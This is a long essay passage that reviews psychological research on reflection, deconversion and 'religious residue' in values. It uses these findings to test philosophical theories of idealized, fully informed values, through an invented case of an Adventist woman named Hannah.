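Perhaps religious belief depends on how people think rather than on what they know. Some psychologists think that belief in gods comes naturally and disbelief takes effort. If so, getting people to think harder should make them less religious, even without new information.

In 2012, Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan published experiments that seemed to confirm this. In the best-known one, 57 Canadian students looked at pictures of a sculpture, either Rodin's *The Thinker* or an ancient Greek discus thrower, and then rated their belief in God from 0 to 100. Those who had seen *The Thinker* averaged about 41, and the others about 62. If the result was real, looking at pictures of a statue lowered belief in God more than eight minutes of tailored argument lowered belief in conspiracy theories.

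Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan's 2012 finding that looking at pictures of Rodin's statue The Thinker reduced belief in God was probably not real. A team led by Clinton Sanchez repeated the experiment in 2017 with more than 900 people and found no significant effect. Other researchers found that several of the 2012 prompts, including the pictures, did not reliably make people think more analytically. Gervais has since called the statue study silly in hindsight.

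Onurcan Yilmaz and Ozan Isler tried a more direct method in *Reflection increases belief in God through self-questioning among non-believers*, with 1,602 Americans in two experiments. In the first, they told some people to say within five seconds how strongly they believed in God, and others to think for twenty seconds before answering. A third group had no time limit. All three groups averaged about 61 out of 100. But among atheists and agnostics, those who had to wait averaged 15 and those who had to hurry averaged 9. Yilmaz and Isler had not planned this comparison, so they ran a second experiment to test it.

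This time 603 people answered twice, first in a hurry and then after a prompt to reflect, on a scale from 1 ("definitely does not exist") to 5 ("definitely exists"). Average belief rose from 3.55 to 3.61, mainly because of changes among non-believers. Most people, 471 of the 603, gave the same answer both times. Of the 89 who first said that God definitely does not exist, 24 changed to "probably does not exist" and one became unsure. Of the 241 who first said that God definitely exists, 20 became less certain. Overall, two people went from disbelief to belief and one went from belief to disbelief.

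The prompt therefore made some people less sure of what they already thought, atheists more often than firm believers. This may be partly an artefact, because someone who has given the lowest possible answer can only stay there or move up, so random changes in answers would look like a rise in belief. A comparison group that answered twice without being prompted to reflect would have helped to rule this out.

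*New research challenges the idea that logical thinking diminishes religious belief* (Dolan, 2026) describes a newer experiment with a stronger prompt, run by Luz Acera Martini and Esteban Freidin in Argentina. They first tested which exercises make people more reflective, using 455 students. Unscrambling sentences that contained words about reasoning, a method borrowed from the 2012 research, had no effect on scores on a reflection test. Training that showed students their own reasoning errors and explained them raised scores modestly. They then gave this training to about half of another 938 students. It made no difference to their religious beliefs, whether or not they enjoyed hard thinking, saw science and religion as opposed, or felt certain of their faith.

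The best of these experiments suggest that thinking carefully for a short time has little effect on how religious people are, in either direction. This result affects Rawls's theory of idealized values less than the others, because he has in mind a person who works through rival views and the arguments for them, perhaps for years. A student who has just learned to spot a reasoning error has not begun that process.

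### Reflection tests and leaving religion

People who habitually think carefully could still differ from people whom a researcher has prompted to do so for an afternoon. The largest study of this question is Byrd, Stich and Sytsma's *Analytic atheism and analytic apostasy across cultures* (2025), which used reflection tests with three questions. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and participants have to work out the price of the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. Another question, which needs almost no arithmetic, is "If you pass the runner in third place, what place are you in?" Many people say second, but the answer is third.

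Byrd and colleagues studied more than 70,000 people across four studies, 65,873 of them in the first. Participants in the first study responded to Google advertisements between 2009 and 2018 and received the results of a personality test in return. Those who got more questions right tended to be slightly less religious, regardless of their education or how much philosophy they had studied. The scores explained only about 1% of the variation in religiosity. This study did not measure whether anyone had left a religion.

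In the later studies, people reported which religion they had grown up in and which they had now. The table shows how much each correct answer multiplied the odds that a person had lost their childhood religion, before and after Byrd and colleagues adjusted for factors such as education, politics and, in most samples, skill with numbers.

| Participants | Number | Odds ratio before adjustment | Odds ratio after adjustment |
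|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 251 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Americans from a second website | 106 | not given | 1.95 |
| Americans and Britons | 741 | 1.14 | 1.55 |
| Users of English-language Google pages, many countries | 5,086 | 1.33 | 1.59 |

The bottom row is the most informative because the sample is much larger and more varied. An odds ratio of 1.33 means that each correct answer multiplies the odds of having left one's religion by 1.33. If 20% of people with no correct answers have left, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds for people with a perfect score of three would then be 0.25 × 1.33³, or about 0.59. This means that 37% of them (0.59 divided by 1.59) would have left and 63% would not.

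The starting figure of 20% for people with no correct answers is invented, and it is too high for this sample, in which only about 19% had left their religion overall. If the starting figure were 13%, the figure for a perfect score would be 26%. With the adjusted odds ratio of 1.59, the original 20% would rise to 50%, but that estimate is very uncertain and is compatible with anything from about 21% to 79%.

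Test scores predicted no better than chance whether someone had become religious since childhood. When Byrd and colleagues excluded from the largest sample everyone who had left a religion, they could no longer detect a link between reflection and being less religious. The link seems to come mostly from those who had left, and people who had never been religious may be no more reflective than believers. This would make sense if many lifelong unbelievers, like many lifelong believers, kept the outlook they grew up with.

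People can also answer correctly without reflecting, since someone good at arithmetic may see at once that the ball costs five cents. In the two later studies, Byrd and colleagues therefore asked people who had answered correctly whether they had considered the tempting answer first. In the largest sample, correct answers from people who had done so predicted leaving about as well as correct answers in general (an odds ratio of 1.31), but the result was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the other variables.

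### Which came first

Byrd and colleagues tested people's reflective thinking only once, after those who left religion had already left. They describe the result as a change within each person because they compared people's current religion with the one they recalled from childhood. But they have no earlier test scores, so they can't tell whether reflective people leave religion or leaving makes people more reflective. Leaving could have that effect because, for example, a woman who spends two years defending her atheism to her parents gets a lot of practice at questioning her first answers.

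The second possibility is serious because Chen and Streib list enjoyment of hard thinking as an outcome of leaving, not a predictor. Their finding doesn't refute the idea that reflection comes first, because enjoying thought is different from being good at it. Someone who loves arguing may still give the wrong answer, ten cents, to the bat-and-ball problem. But the finding does show that leavers and stayers can come to think differently after the leavers have left.

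A 2025 analysis by Michael Stagnaro and Gordon Pennycook covered more than 50,000 people in 16 countries. As Byrd and colleagues summarize it, leavers who had become atheists were the most reflective group. But people whose beliefs had changed a great deal were more reflective than theists who had never changed, whether they had joined a religion or left one.

This seems to conflict with Byrd and colleagues, who found no link with conversion. But Stagnaro and Pennycook compared converts specifically with lifelong theists. Byrd and colleagues also had only 20 converts among the 741 people in their third study, so they could easily have missed a small difference. If both results hold up, careful thinkers are somewhat more likely than others to change their religion, usually by leaving it but sometimes by taking one up.

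That would be limited support for responsiveness. People who check their first impressions would be less likely to keep a religion merely because they started with it. But these surveys don't show which facts or arguments the reflective leavers had encountered.

### What philosophers believe about God

Professional philosophers have practice in reasoning, and many have taught the main arguments about God. In the first PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers carried out in 2009, 931 members of leading philosophy departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, answered thirty philosophical questions. 73% accepted or leaned toward atheism, and 15% accepted or leaned toward theism. In a larger survey in 2020, the figures were 67% and 19%. The rest were mostly undecided or rejected the choice.

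Of the 47 respondents in 2009 who worked on the philosophy of religion, 34 (72%) accepted or leaned toward theism, and only 9 favored atheism. If expertise means knowing the arguments about God in detail, then most of the experts were believers, although most philosophers were not.

A believer might conclude that the arguments for God are better than most philosophers realize, and that people see this when they study them properly. An atheist might reply that people who already believe in God are more likely to want a career studying religion. In the survey, about 136 of the 931 philosophers were theists, and a quarter of those theists worked on religion, compared with about 1% of the roughly 680 atheists. A preference this strong could produce the whole difference even if no philosopher changed their mind.

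If there had been no such preference, and the 47 specialists had started out with the same mix of views as their colleagues, about 7 of them would have been theists. About 27 of the others would then have had to come to believe in God while studying the arguments. People would surely have noticed if more than half of the field had converted.

Self-reports from philosophers of religion also suggest that selection matters a great deal. In a study published in 2018, the philosopher Helen De Cruz asked them how they came to the subject and whether their views had changed. Many traced their interest to a religious upbringing or to a wish to understand or defend their faith. Some had lost or found faith along the way, and others said philosophy had made their beliefs more tentative. De Cruz concluded that upbringing and education influence what philosophers of religion think, and she was inclined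 to see this as a concern. Her respondents may have misremembered their pasts, though philosophers have little to gain by admitting that their upbringing shaped their conclusions.

People also leave the philosophy of religion. In 2010 Keith Parsons, an atheist who had written on religion for years, announced that he was giving it up because he could no longer take the arguments for God seriously enough to teach them. If others leave for the same reason, a survey of those who remain will miss the people whose study moved them most firmly toward atheism.

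Selection may also affect philosophy as a whole. A devout undergraduate who wants to think about God may prefer a seminary to a philosophy department, and one who considers a doctorate may hesitate to join a profession with so few believers. The large atheist majority among philosophers is therefore no better a measure of how reasoning affects faith than the theist majority among the specialists. Byrd and colleagues mention earlier work by Byrd alone, in which more reflective people were more often atheists in samples that included academic philosophers. This makes it less likely that selection alone explains the majority. But the correlation was moderate, and it too leaves open whether reflectiveness or atheism came first.

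### Expert disagreement about the arguments

De Cruz and her colleague Johan De Smedt tested whether philosophers who disagree about God still agree about how strong each argument is. This is possible because two people can both think that suffering is good evidence against God and that the order of nature is good evidence for God, but weigh them differently. De Cruz and De Smedt asked several hundred philosophers to rate well-known arguments on both sides. Theists rated the arguments for God as stronger, and the arguments against God as weaker, than atheists did.

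Philosophers might hold their beliefs because they find certain arguments strong, as we would expect if they are responsive to arguments, or they might find those arguments strong because they already accept the conclusions. One survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but philosophers who were believers when they entered the field can hardly have acquired their belief from arguments they met later.

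Disagreement among specialists is a greater problem for the idea that reflection leads to agreement than differences between more and less educated people. A teenager who left school at 14 may simply not have heard the relevant facts. A theist and an atheist who have both taught the argument from evil for twenty years have read much the same books and know each other's replies. If they still disagree, the cause may be different experiences, or different views about how much support a strange claim needs, rather than missing arguments. Smith could say that one of them has reasoned badly, but he would need some way to tell which.

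The disagreement may not be permanent. Neither philosopher has the complete knowledge that Railton or Smith stipulates, and a fully informed person would know whether God exists. Experts in other subjects have disagreed for generations until better evidence settled the matter. The surveys are evidence against expecting people to converge merely by learning the arguments now available and thinking hard about them.

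A better test would follow several hundred philosophy students from their first term to the end of a doctorate, recording what they believed about God before they read anything, which courses they chose and who dropped out. If the beliefs of those who studied the philosophy of religion converged more than those of equally religious students who studied logic or ethics, that would give some support to the idea that reflection leads people to agree. If believers and atheists both kept their original beliefs and only learned to argue for them better, the starting point would matter more than anything they learned.

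## What happens to values after belief is lost

Theories of informed values predict what people will care about once they know more. Studies of belief and membership test these predictions only indirectly, because a woman who stops believing in God may or may not stop wanting to forgive people, respect her elders or spend Sunday mornings singing with her neighbours. Most research on deconversion does not address these questions. The measures Chen and Streib list, for example, mainly concern religiosity, personality and well-being.

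Most of the evidence on values comes from two questionnaires. In one, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, people rate how important various goals are as guiding principles in their lives, and their answers are grouped into ten basic values: tradition, conformity, security, benevolence (concern for people close to oneself), universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), self-direction (thinking and acting independently), stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power. The second covers five "moral foundations": care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which includes objecting to acts that seem disgusting.

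### Between believers and people who never believed

The psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and his colleagues use the term "religious residue" for the religious habits, feelings and values that persist after a person stops identifying as religious. Their paper *Religious residue* compares religious, formerly religious and never religious people. *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (Young, 2020) describes their first study, a survey of just over 3,000 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21% of whom were formerly religious. In all three places, religious people rated themselves the most helpful and most wanted everyone in a group to do well, followed by the formerly religious and then the never religious.

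Van Tongeren, the psychologists Sam Hardy and Nathan DeWall, and the sociologist Philip Schwadel then looked for the same pattern in Americans' morals and values. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) covers moral foundations in three samples, the largest of which included 2,071 adolescents and young adults surveyed four times. *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (2021) covers Schwartz's values in people whom researchers followed from adolescence into their mid-to-late twenties. The table combines two summaries of this work, The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values* and Gayman's *‘Residue effect’* (2021).

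| Moral concern or value | Where the formerly religious stood |
|---|---|
| Care, loyalty, authority, purity | Between the religious and the never religious |
| Fairness | About level with the religious |
| Security, conformity, tradition | Between the religious and the never religious |
| Benevolence | Not clearly different from the never religious |
| Self-direction, hedonism, achievement | Above the never religious |

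The bottom row is hard to explain as a residue of religion. Religious people usually value pleasure and independence less than others do, so any residue should make former believers value them less than the never religious do. Schwadel and his colleagues suggest that people who leave may be enjoying freedoms that their religion had restricted. Or perhaps people who already valued independence and pleasure were the most likely to leave.

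A more recent study found no residue in a different set of moral values. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a poster, reports on 1,304 American adults who answered questions about values that help people cooperate, such as duty to family, heroism and deference. The religious, the formerly religious and the never religious did not differ significantly. Since the religious did not stand out on these values, former believers had nothing distinctive to retain. Only 20% of the former believers said they had once been deeply committed to their religion. Samples like this one probably include many people who stopped identifying as religious but changed little else, so there is little reason to expect a large change in their values.

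### How long the residue lasts

The residue seems to fade. Hardy told Deseret News that people who leave "basically become gradually more like nones", meaning people without a religion, though he said this takes a while. The article also reports that studies following the same people over time find that those who leave come to care less about loyalty, authority and purity than they did when they were religious. Cranney and colleagues say the same of charitable giving. The American surveys of values covered only ten or eleven years, so they can't show whether a trace remains at age fifty.

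Some of the apparent fading could be due to the age at which people left. A 27-year-old who left at 15 has been out of religion for longer than one who left at 24, but she also spent nine fewer years in it. If her values are closer to those of people who were never religious, the reason may be her fewer years in religion rather than her additional years outside it. The changes within individuals suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

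Religion's lasting influence on values is strongest among former evangelical Protestants. It is weaker and less consistent among former Catholics and former mainline Protestants, according to The Conversation. Schwadel thinks evangelicals may differ because they take part in their religion more and hear its message more often.

Chen and Streib wrote in an early version of their abstract that signs of a residue "appear to be overturned" as religion becomes irrelevant to people who have left. The published abstract drops this sentence, so it is best to treat the claim as tentative. It also conflicts with this research less than it seems to, because both teams describe traces that weaken with time, and they measured different things. Chen and Streib mostly tracked how religious their participants were. A man could lose all interest in God within a few years and still feel at sixty that children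 should obey their parents.

### Giving and helping

Because people can call themselves helpful without helping, Van Tongeren's team also tested whether 1,626 people in the same three places would give money or time. Participants could donate part of their payment to the charity Save the Children and offer five to fifteen minutes for an extra survey. Former believers donated less than current believers but more than people who had never been religious. The pattern differed for time, where current believers who volunteered offered more than volunteers in either of the other groups.

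Young points out that the participants had all just answered questions about their religion, which may have reminded current and former believers of how religious people are supposed to behave. Van Tongeren considers this unlikely because the participants had also answered many other questions.

A study in Granada, Spain, is less open to the same objection because its questionnaire had more than 100 items on many subjects. In *Religious Pro-Sociality*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Neuman (2014) report on 766 adults who made decisions about real money in their own homes. In one, they divided €20 between themselves and an anonymous stranger. Others tested how they bargained, whether they trusted a stranger and whether they repaid trust. Of the 240 people with no religion, 94 had grown up Catholic. In all five decisions, these former Catholics behaved much like the other people without a religion.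 There was no sign of a residue, though with only 94 former Catholics, the study could have missed a modest one.

Churchgoing did predict generosity in Granada. Catholics who attended at least once a month gave the stranger about €1.50 more than people without a religion did, while less active Catholics did not give clearly more or less. Brañas-Garza and colleagues conclude that helping has more to do with what adults practise now than with how their parents raised them. Generous people may also be more inclined to go to church.

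Research that follows people over time supports a modest effect of attending religious services. Aksoy and Wiertz (2024) used two large British surveys that return to the same people, adjusted for everything about a person that stays constant, and found that attending more often makes people somewhat more trusting of others in general. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists use cutting-edge analysis*, reports on a study of 33,198 New Zealanders by Joseph Bulbulia and his colleagues. They estimated that donations and volunteering would both rise if everyone attended at least four times a month. If nobody attended, they estimated that volunteering would fall slightly, but the effect on donations was unclear. Few New Zealanders attend now, as Bulbulia notes, so the second estimate averages over many people who would not change their behavior and is little guide to what happens when a weekly churchgoer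 stops.

Van Tongeren's third study also used New Zealand data, from 2009 to 2017. In any given year, people were much more likely to lose their religion and keep volunteering than to lose it and stop. He takes this as evidence of a religious residue. But many people volunteer out of habit or because they like the work, whatever they believe. To attribute their continued volunteering to religion, we would need to know at least how often people who kept their faith stopped volunteering in the same year.

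### Whether leavers were different all along

Former believers' values could fall between those of current believers and people who were never religious even if no one's values had changed. Suppose 100 religious teenagers rate the importance of tradition at 5 out of 7 on average, and teenagers with no religion rate it at 3. Thirty of the religious teenagers later leave their religion. These thirty had averaged 4 from the beginning, so the seventy who stay must have averaged about 5.4. A researcher who surveys them all at 25 will find averages of 5.4, 4 and 3, and may well describe the 4 as a residue of religion.

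In *Psychological changes during faith exit*, Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018) followed Chinese Protestants for three years and compared the values of those who left the faith with the values of those who stayed. While they were still Christians, the future leavers already had beliefs and values closer to those that other studies had found in nonbelievers than in believers. After they left, their values changed in much the same way as those of the people who stayed, except that the value they placed on stimulation rose more.

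This is the most direct test of transfer so far, and the result counts against it. If tradition and conformity had depended on faith, they should have fallen faster among people who lost their faith, but they did not. However, the study covered only three years, and people who left near the end had hardly any time to change. Hui and colleagues think that beliefs and values may have begun to shift long before anyone left.

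In *Psychological Predictors of Chinese Christians' Church Attendance and Religious Steadfastness*, an earlier study from the same group (Hui, Lau and colleagues), 932 Christians answered three surveys within about a year, and 52 of them stopped calling themselves Christian. People who placed less value on tradition were more likely to leave. The researchers recognized that this is partly circular, since Schwartz's idea of tradition includes following religious norms. When they repeated the analysis without tradition, they found that leavers had put more weight on self-direction, stimulation and power. Each extra point on a nine-point scale went with roughly triple the odds of leaving for self-direction (an odds ratio of 1/0.34, or 2.9) and roughly double for power. These figures are imprecise because only 52 people left.

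Not going to church predicted leaving much more strongly than any of these values did. Christians who had not attended in the month before the first survey had about nine times the odds of leaving compared with those who had. Some of them may already have been losing their faith, so the values researchers recorded before people left did not necessarily change before their beliefs did.

Religious identity and values probably influence each other. *How Do Religious Identities and Basic Value Orientations Affect Each Other* (2014), by Chris Sibley and Joseph Bulbulia, tracked 1,571 religious New Zealanders for a year. Those who valued openness to change more at the start came to identify less with their religion. Those who identified weakly with their religion came to value tradition less. Only the second change is the kind that transfer predicts, and it was limited to tradition and related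 conservative values.

Chan, Lau and colleagues found something similar in *Causal relationship between religiosity and value priorities*, a study of 695 Chinese Christians and nonbelievers. The two groups differed on all ten values at the start. Over the next three years, being a Christian predicted changes in only four of them. Relative to nonbelievers, Christians came to value tradition more and self-direction, hedonism and security less. For the other six, including benevolence and conformity, the original difference may come from parents and friends, or from the kind of person who becomes a Christian. If religion didn't produce these values, there is no particular reason to expect people to lose them when they lose their belief.

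Chan and colleagues also mention a separate study of people who became Christians, which found that values did not predict who would convert, but some values changed afterwards. The results for people who left were nearly the reverse. One possible reason is that converts join a group that meets every week and teaches particular values, while few people who leave join a group that teaches them to care less about tradition.

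### Politics and changing generations

Research on politics also points to values people held before they left. In BYU Magazine's *Forecasting Faith*, Justin Dyer, who studies religion at Brigham Young University, says politics is now the best predictor of leaving a faith, at both extremes. He adds that people whose politics and religion conflict are more likely to side with their politics. Whether leaving then changes people's politics is much less clear.

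In the opinion piece *America isn’t becoming less spiritual — it’s becoming differently spiritual*, Schnabel (2025) uses the same idea to explain why religious decline in the United States has paused. He argues that most people whose personal values clashed with their church's demands have already left, so fewer of the remaining members want to leave. If he is right, current members' values should be closer to their churches' teaching than members' values were twenty years ago.

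A similar process may operate between generations. *Religiosity Decline in Europe* proposes that Europeans became less religious partly because each new generation held different basic values from the one before. The proposal rests on the European Social Survey, which samples new people in each round, so the data can show that values and religiosity changed together but not which changed first in any person's life.

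### Three ways a value can depend on religion

These studies classify values by their content. To judge transfer, it is more useful to ask how each value depended on the religion:

- A *derived* value exists only because of a religious belief, like wanting to give away exactly a tenth of one's income because God commands it.
- A *supported* value has religious reasons behind it but could stand without them, as forgiveness can.
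- A *practice* value is attachment to the religious activity itself, such as worshipping with other people.

Two people can hold the same value for different reasons. A man who honours his parents only because the Ten Commandments require it has a derived value. His sister, who honours them because she is grateful to them, has a supported one. No questionnaire in this research asked people why they valued something, so sorting values into these two kinds has to rely on how people usually hold them.

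Transfer should be strongest for derived values. Respect for authority, purity and tradition are probably the closest to derived values that researchers have measured, and they weakened only over years after people left their religion. Such values might therefore be able to outlast the belief behind them. But the American studies classify people by whether they identify with a religion, and most Americans who leave one still believe in God or call themselves religious or spiritual. A woman who no longer calls herself a Baptist but still thinks God forbids drinking has kept both the belief and the value, so her case isn't evidence against transfer.

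A value can also accompany a religion without following from its teaching. Americans who grew up without a religion and then joined one rated security even higher than lifelong members did. In Hong Kong, Christians rated it lower than nonbelievers did, and the gap widened over three years. Christian doctrine is unlikely to require people to value security more in the United States and less in Hong Kong.

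How much people value care and fairness seems to depend very little on religion. In one part of *The amoral atheist*, religiosity explained 1% of the variation in these values, and none after an adjustment for political orientation. It explained about a quarter of the variation in how much people cared about loyalty, authority and purity, and 11% after the same adjustment. Many people without a religion say they can be moral without one, but The Conversation reports that 44% of Americans said in 2019 that morality requires belief in God.

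Benevolence, the closest of Schwartz's values to forgiveness, may do more to sustain faith than faith does to sustain it. Chan and colleagues found that Christians who placed a higher value on benevolence grew in their faith over the next two years, both in devotion to God and in concern for others. The Protestants who later left their faith had valued benevolence less while they were still believers.

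Practice values probably depend on whether the person keeps taking part. In Granada, regular churchgoers showed the extra generosity, but people who had merely grown up Catholic did not. Private practice can continue without a congregation, as it did for many of the Bielefeld deconverts. Almost nothing is known about whether people who leave still want to worship with others. Schwartz's questionnaire does not distinguish someone who misses the hymns from someone who is glad never to hear them again.

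### Which changes first

The transfer assumption looks false as a general rule. It may hold, slowly and incompletely, for values that come directly from religious teaching. There seems to be little to transfer for care and fairness, and generosity appears to follow religious attendance more closely than a religious upbringing.

When values and belief do change together, the values may change first. Suppose a student from a strict home starts to prize making her own decisions at seventeen, stops going to church at nineteen and stops believing in God at twenty-two. A survey at twenty-five would record an unbeliever who values independence, just as it would if she had come to value independence because she lost her faith. To tell the two histories apart, researchers would have to measure her values, belief and membership separately every year or so, beginning well before she left. They could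 also ask her at sixteen which of her values she would keep if there were no God, and check her answer later. The Hong Kong and New Zealand studies come closest to this, and both found that a taste for independence or novelty came before the move away from religion.

If the student's history is typical, people who leave their religion are a poor guide to what other believers would want if they learned the same facts. The student already valued independence before she began reading. A contented believer who read the same books might also lose her faith, but the reading would not necessarily make her value independence.

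## Whether the findings count against idealized values

There may be no fact about what a believer would value on reflection if a contented believer and a restless one can read the same books and come away wanting different things. The research on deconversion seems to support that conclusion. A defender of idealized values can answer that how people actually change their minds doesn't matter, because a false belief is false however firmly someone holds it. Both arguments are partly right, but each proves less than it first seems to.

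### The argument from circumstance

The sceptical argument has five steps:

1. Deep changes of outlook depend heavily on a person's company and circumstances.
2. Idealized reflection extends the same process.
3. So the outcome of idealized reflection depends on similar details, such as whom the person talks to and what they read first.
4. Nothing makes one version of these details the correct one.
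5. So no single answer says what the believer would value.

The evidence supports the claim that real changes of outlook depend heavily, though not entirely, on accidents. The home people grew up in predicts whether they stay in their religion, and what their parents did predicts their belief better than how reflectively they think. But relevant facts lowered belief in conspiracy theories within minutes, and reflective people are somewhat more likely to leave a religion. Most of this evidence also concerns belief and membership, while the conclusion is about values. Some values of people who later left were already different while they still believed. This gives a defender of idealized values only limited help, because those earlier values presumably came from temperament, parents and friends, which are accidents too.

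Showing that idealized reflection extends the same process is much harder. Brandt kept prestige and reward out of his procedure because he knew they influence people. Railton stipulates what his informed adviser, Hannah-Plus, knows, so she never had to learn any of it from a friend. Objecting to these accounts because real believers follow their friends is a bit like objecting to the idea of a fair trial because many juries are biased. The objection is stronger against Rawls, whose reflective person has to work through the arguments, and against Yudkowsky, who deliberately includes growing up together.

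A theorist who stipulates that a person knows the facts still has to say in what form the person knows them, and whether it matters how she learned them.

### Getting all the facts into one mind

In a 1988 article on Brandt, the philosopher David Velleman argued that a person can think of the same fact in many ways, such as in words, as a picture or as a number. Each can be accurate and vivid, yet they may affect what the person wants differently. Hannah could think about the editing behind a book of the Bible by picturing a devoted scribe working by lamplight or a committee crossing out awkward verses. Both pictures might fit the facts, but the scribe could make her love the book more, while the committee could make her wonder why she ever obeyed it. Brandt asks for an ideally vivid presentation, but several presentations fit that description equally well.

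In 1994, David Sobel raised a difficulty about comparing whole lives. To compare two lives, a person needs to know what each is like from the inside, which a description can't fully convey. One of his examples is an Amish woman who doesn't know what else society offers. An adviser who has already lived in a city can't learn what the woman's life is like by moving to an Amish farm, because the woman's ignorance is part of her experience. If the adviser lives on the farm first, she will then experience the city as an Amish person would. Sobel considered wiping the adviser's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but he doubted that this would give her one reliable point of view from which to compare the lives.

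Connie Rosati argued a year later that how information affects a person depends on what that person is like. Prayer may mean something different to a trusting person who is quick to feel awe than to a wary one. To appreciate both a life of worship and a life without it, Hannah might need traits that don't fit together in one person. If a theorist gives her those traits anyway, the resulting person may know everything but no longer be much like Hannah.

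A defender could drop the learning and imagine an adviser who has all the facts at once. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has been drawn to theories of this kind, doubts that this picks out only one adviser. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It prefers a world of intricate light patterns to a world of happy puppies, and it can't explain why in terms he would understand. He can't tell whether this being has found something precious or has gone badly wrong. Many such beings could develop from him, all fully informed but wanting different things.

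### Hannah's reflection in two orders

Suppose that over three years Hannah, the Adventist, reads about who wrote the books of the Bible and about the early history of her church. Its founders had followed William Miller, who expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. One of them, Ellen White, whom Adventists regard as a prophet, used passages from other writers without crediting them. In those years Hannah also nurses her mother through a final illness at home, and women from the congregation bring meals and sit up with them at night.

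If her mother falls ill first, Hannah starts reading with a fresh memory of her church at its best. She reads the history of 1844 as a story about people who were badly wrong and went on looking after one another. If the reading comes first, she has stopped trusting the church by the time her mother falls ill. She is grateful for the meals, but when a visitor talks about the resurrection, she thinks the visitor is avoiding the subject of death.

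In both versions, she finally learns for certain that there is no God, which has been true in her example from the start. The table shows what she might then want.

| Hannah's original wish | Illness first, then reading | Reading first, then illness |
|---|---|---|
| To give exactly a tenth of her income | Gone; she gives what she can to the congregation's sick | Gone; she gives what she can to a hospice |
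| To rest on Saturday | Still there, for the quiet and the family meal | Gone; the day reminds her of having been misled |
| To forgive people | Stronger | Stronger |
| To have her children share her faith | She wants them to grow up in the congregation, whatever they believe | She wants them to grow up outside it |

Both versions of Hannah have the same facts about the world, and each can learn that the other order would have led to a different result. They agree about the tithe, which was supported only by a false belief, and about forgiveness, which never depended on a false belief. They disagree about the Sabbath and the children, where attachment matters more than doctrine.

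The case of the two Hannahs is invented, so it can't show that order matters this much for real people. The experiments in Arizona and Nairobi didn't vary the order in which people learned things. The nearest evidence is that reflective thinking predicted disbelief only among people who had seen relatively few displays of faith, which suggests that earlier experience can change the effect of later thought. The two Hannahs might also grow more alike over the years, as former believers seem to grow more like people who were never religious. But a theorist who wants a single answer needs a reason to think the difference would disappear completely, and the research doesn't provide one.

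### Correcting for irrelevant influences

Perhaps a well-informed Hannah would notice that the order of events had influenced her and correct for it. Philosophers often discuss this kind of correction using the case of G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later realized that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements true by their meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction and was disturbed to think he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

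White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, argues that such discoveries give little reason for doubt on their own. On his view, Cohen should be troubled that other able people disagree with him, or would if they existed. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that the origin of a belief can be a problem even if nobody disagrees. In her example, someone in an experiment reads data about pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients and becomes convinced that it works. The experimenters then reveal that they used hidden visual cues to push half of the participants toward that conclusion. The participant can't argue that she must have been in the other half because pet therapy works, since that would rely on the belief in question.

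Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. By this principle, Hannah can't dismiss the accident of her birth by saying she was lucky to have parents who kept the true Sabbath, and an atheist from a secular Danish family can't dismiss his by calling himself lucky either.

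In *Scaling the 'Brick Wall'*, Axtell (2019) discusses a similar exercise for believers who dismiss every religion but their own. They imagine having grown up in one of the others and ask whether they would then have dismissed their actual religion as false. The exercise need not destroy anyone's faith, but a person who did it honestly would probably rely less on accidents of birth, and this answers part of the argument from circumstance.

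It answers the part about beliefs better than the part about values. If the two Hannahs disagreed about whether God exists, at least one of them would be wrong, and learning about each other could give both a reason to doubt. But if they disagree about how to spend Saturdays, then on many theories of idealized values there is no further fact that one of them has missed. Vavova also counts incoherence and violating one's own standards as mistakes, and Hannah might find such mistakes among her wishes. But both versions of her could be coherent and meet their own standards and still disagree.

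### Choosing what to remove

Some idealization seems necessary if people can ever be wrong about what matters. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, points out that if disapproving of an act were enough to make it wrong for the person who disapproves, no one could make moral progress and reflection would be pointless.

In 2005 David Enoch asked why someone who bases values on people's attitudes should idealize those attitudes. We make sure a watch has a good battery because we want it to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch made it noon by pointing to twelve, any reading would be right, and a new battery would improve nothing. Similarly, a philosopher who thinks values exist independently of us has an obvious reason to prefer well-informed judges, but one who thinks our attitudes create values needs a different reason.

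Sobel replied that there is a reason to idealize. People want things as they imagine them, and better information directs their wants at things as they really are. This explanation fits Fred, who asked for box A but wanted the diamond, and Hannah, who doesn't want to give money to a God who isn't there. Enoch was not satisfied. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he observes that philosophers who base values on our responses usually privilege some responses over others. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders have missed that idealization can play very different roles in these theories. He believes that a theory basing a person's good on their attitudes does require idealization, but not in the way most such theorists suppose.

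For Hannah, the choice of what to remove could decide the outcome. An atheist might consider the company of other Adventists a source of bias and leave it out. An Adventist might say that the real source of bias is pride, and that nobody can judge the matter without first praying and being willing to obey. Blanchard and Paul, in *Transformative Experience and the Problem of Religious Disagreement*, describe a believer who makes much the same demand of a sceptic, arguing that God would offer evidence only to people with the right attitude. A procedure for ideal reflection designed by either side would probably favour that side's conclusion. Choosing between the two procedures requires already having a view about which influences distort judgment and which improve it.

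Carlsmith considers letting the person choose how to reflect. But Hannah may be undecided, and if her present opinion settles the question, it becomes the one opinion she can't be wrong about. If an idealized Hannah chooses instead, someone has to decide how to idealize her. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about the best voting procedure to use the best procedure to vote on it.

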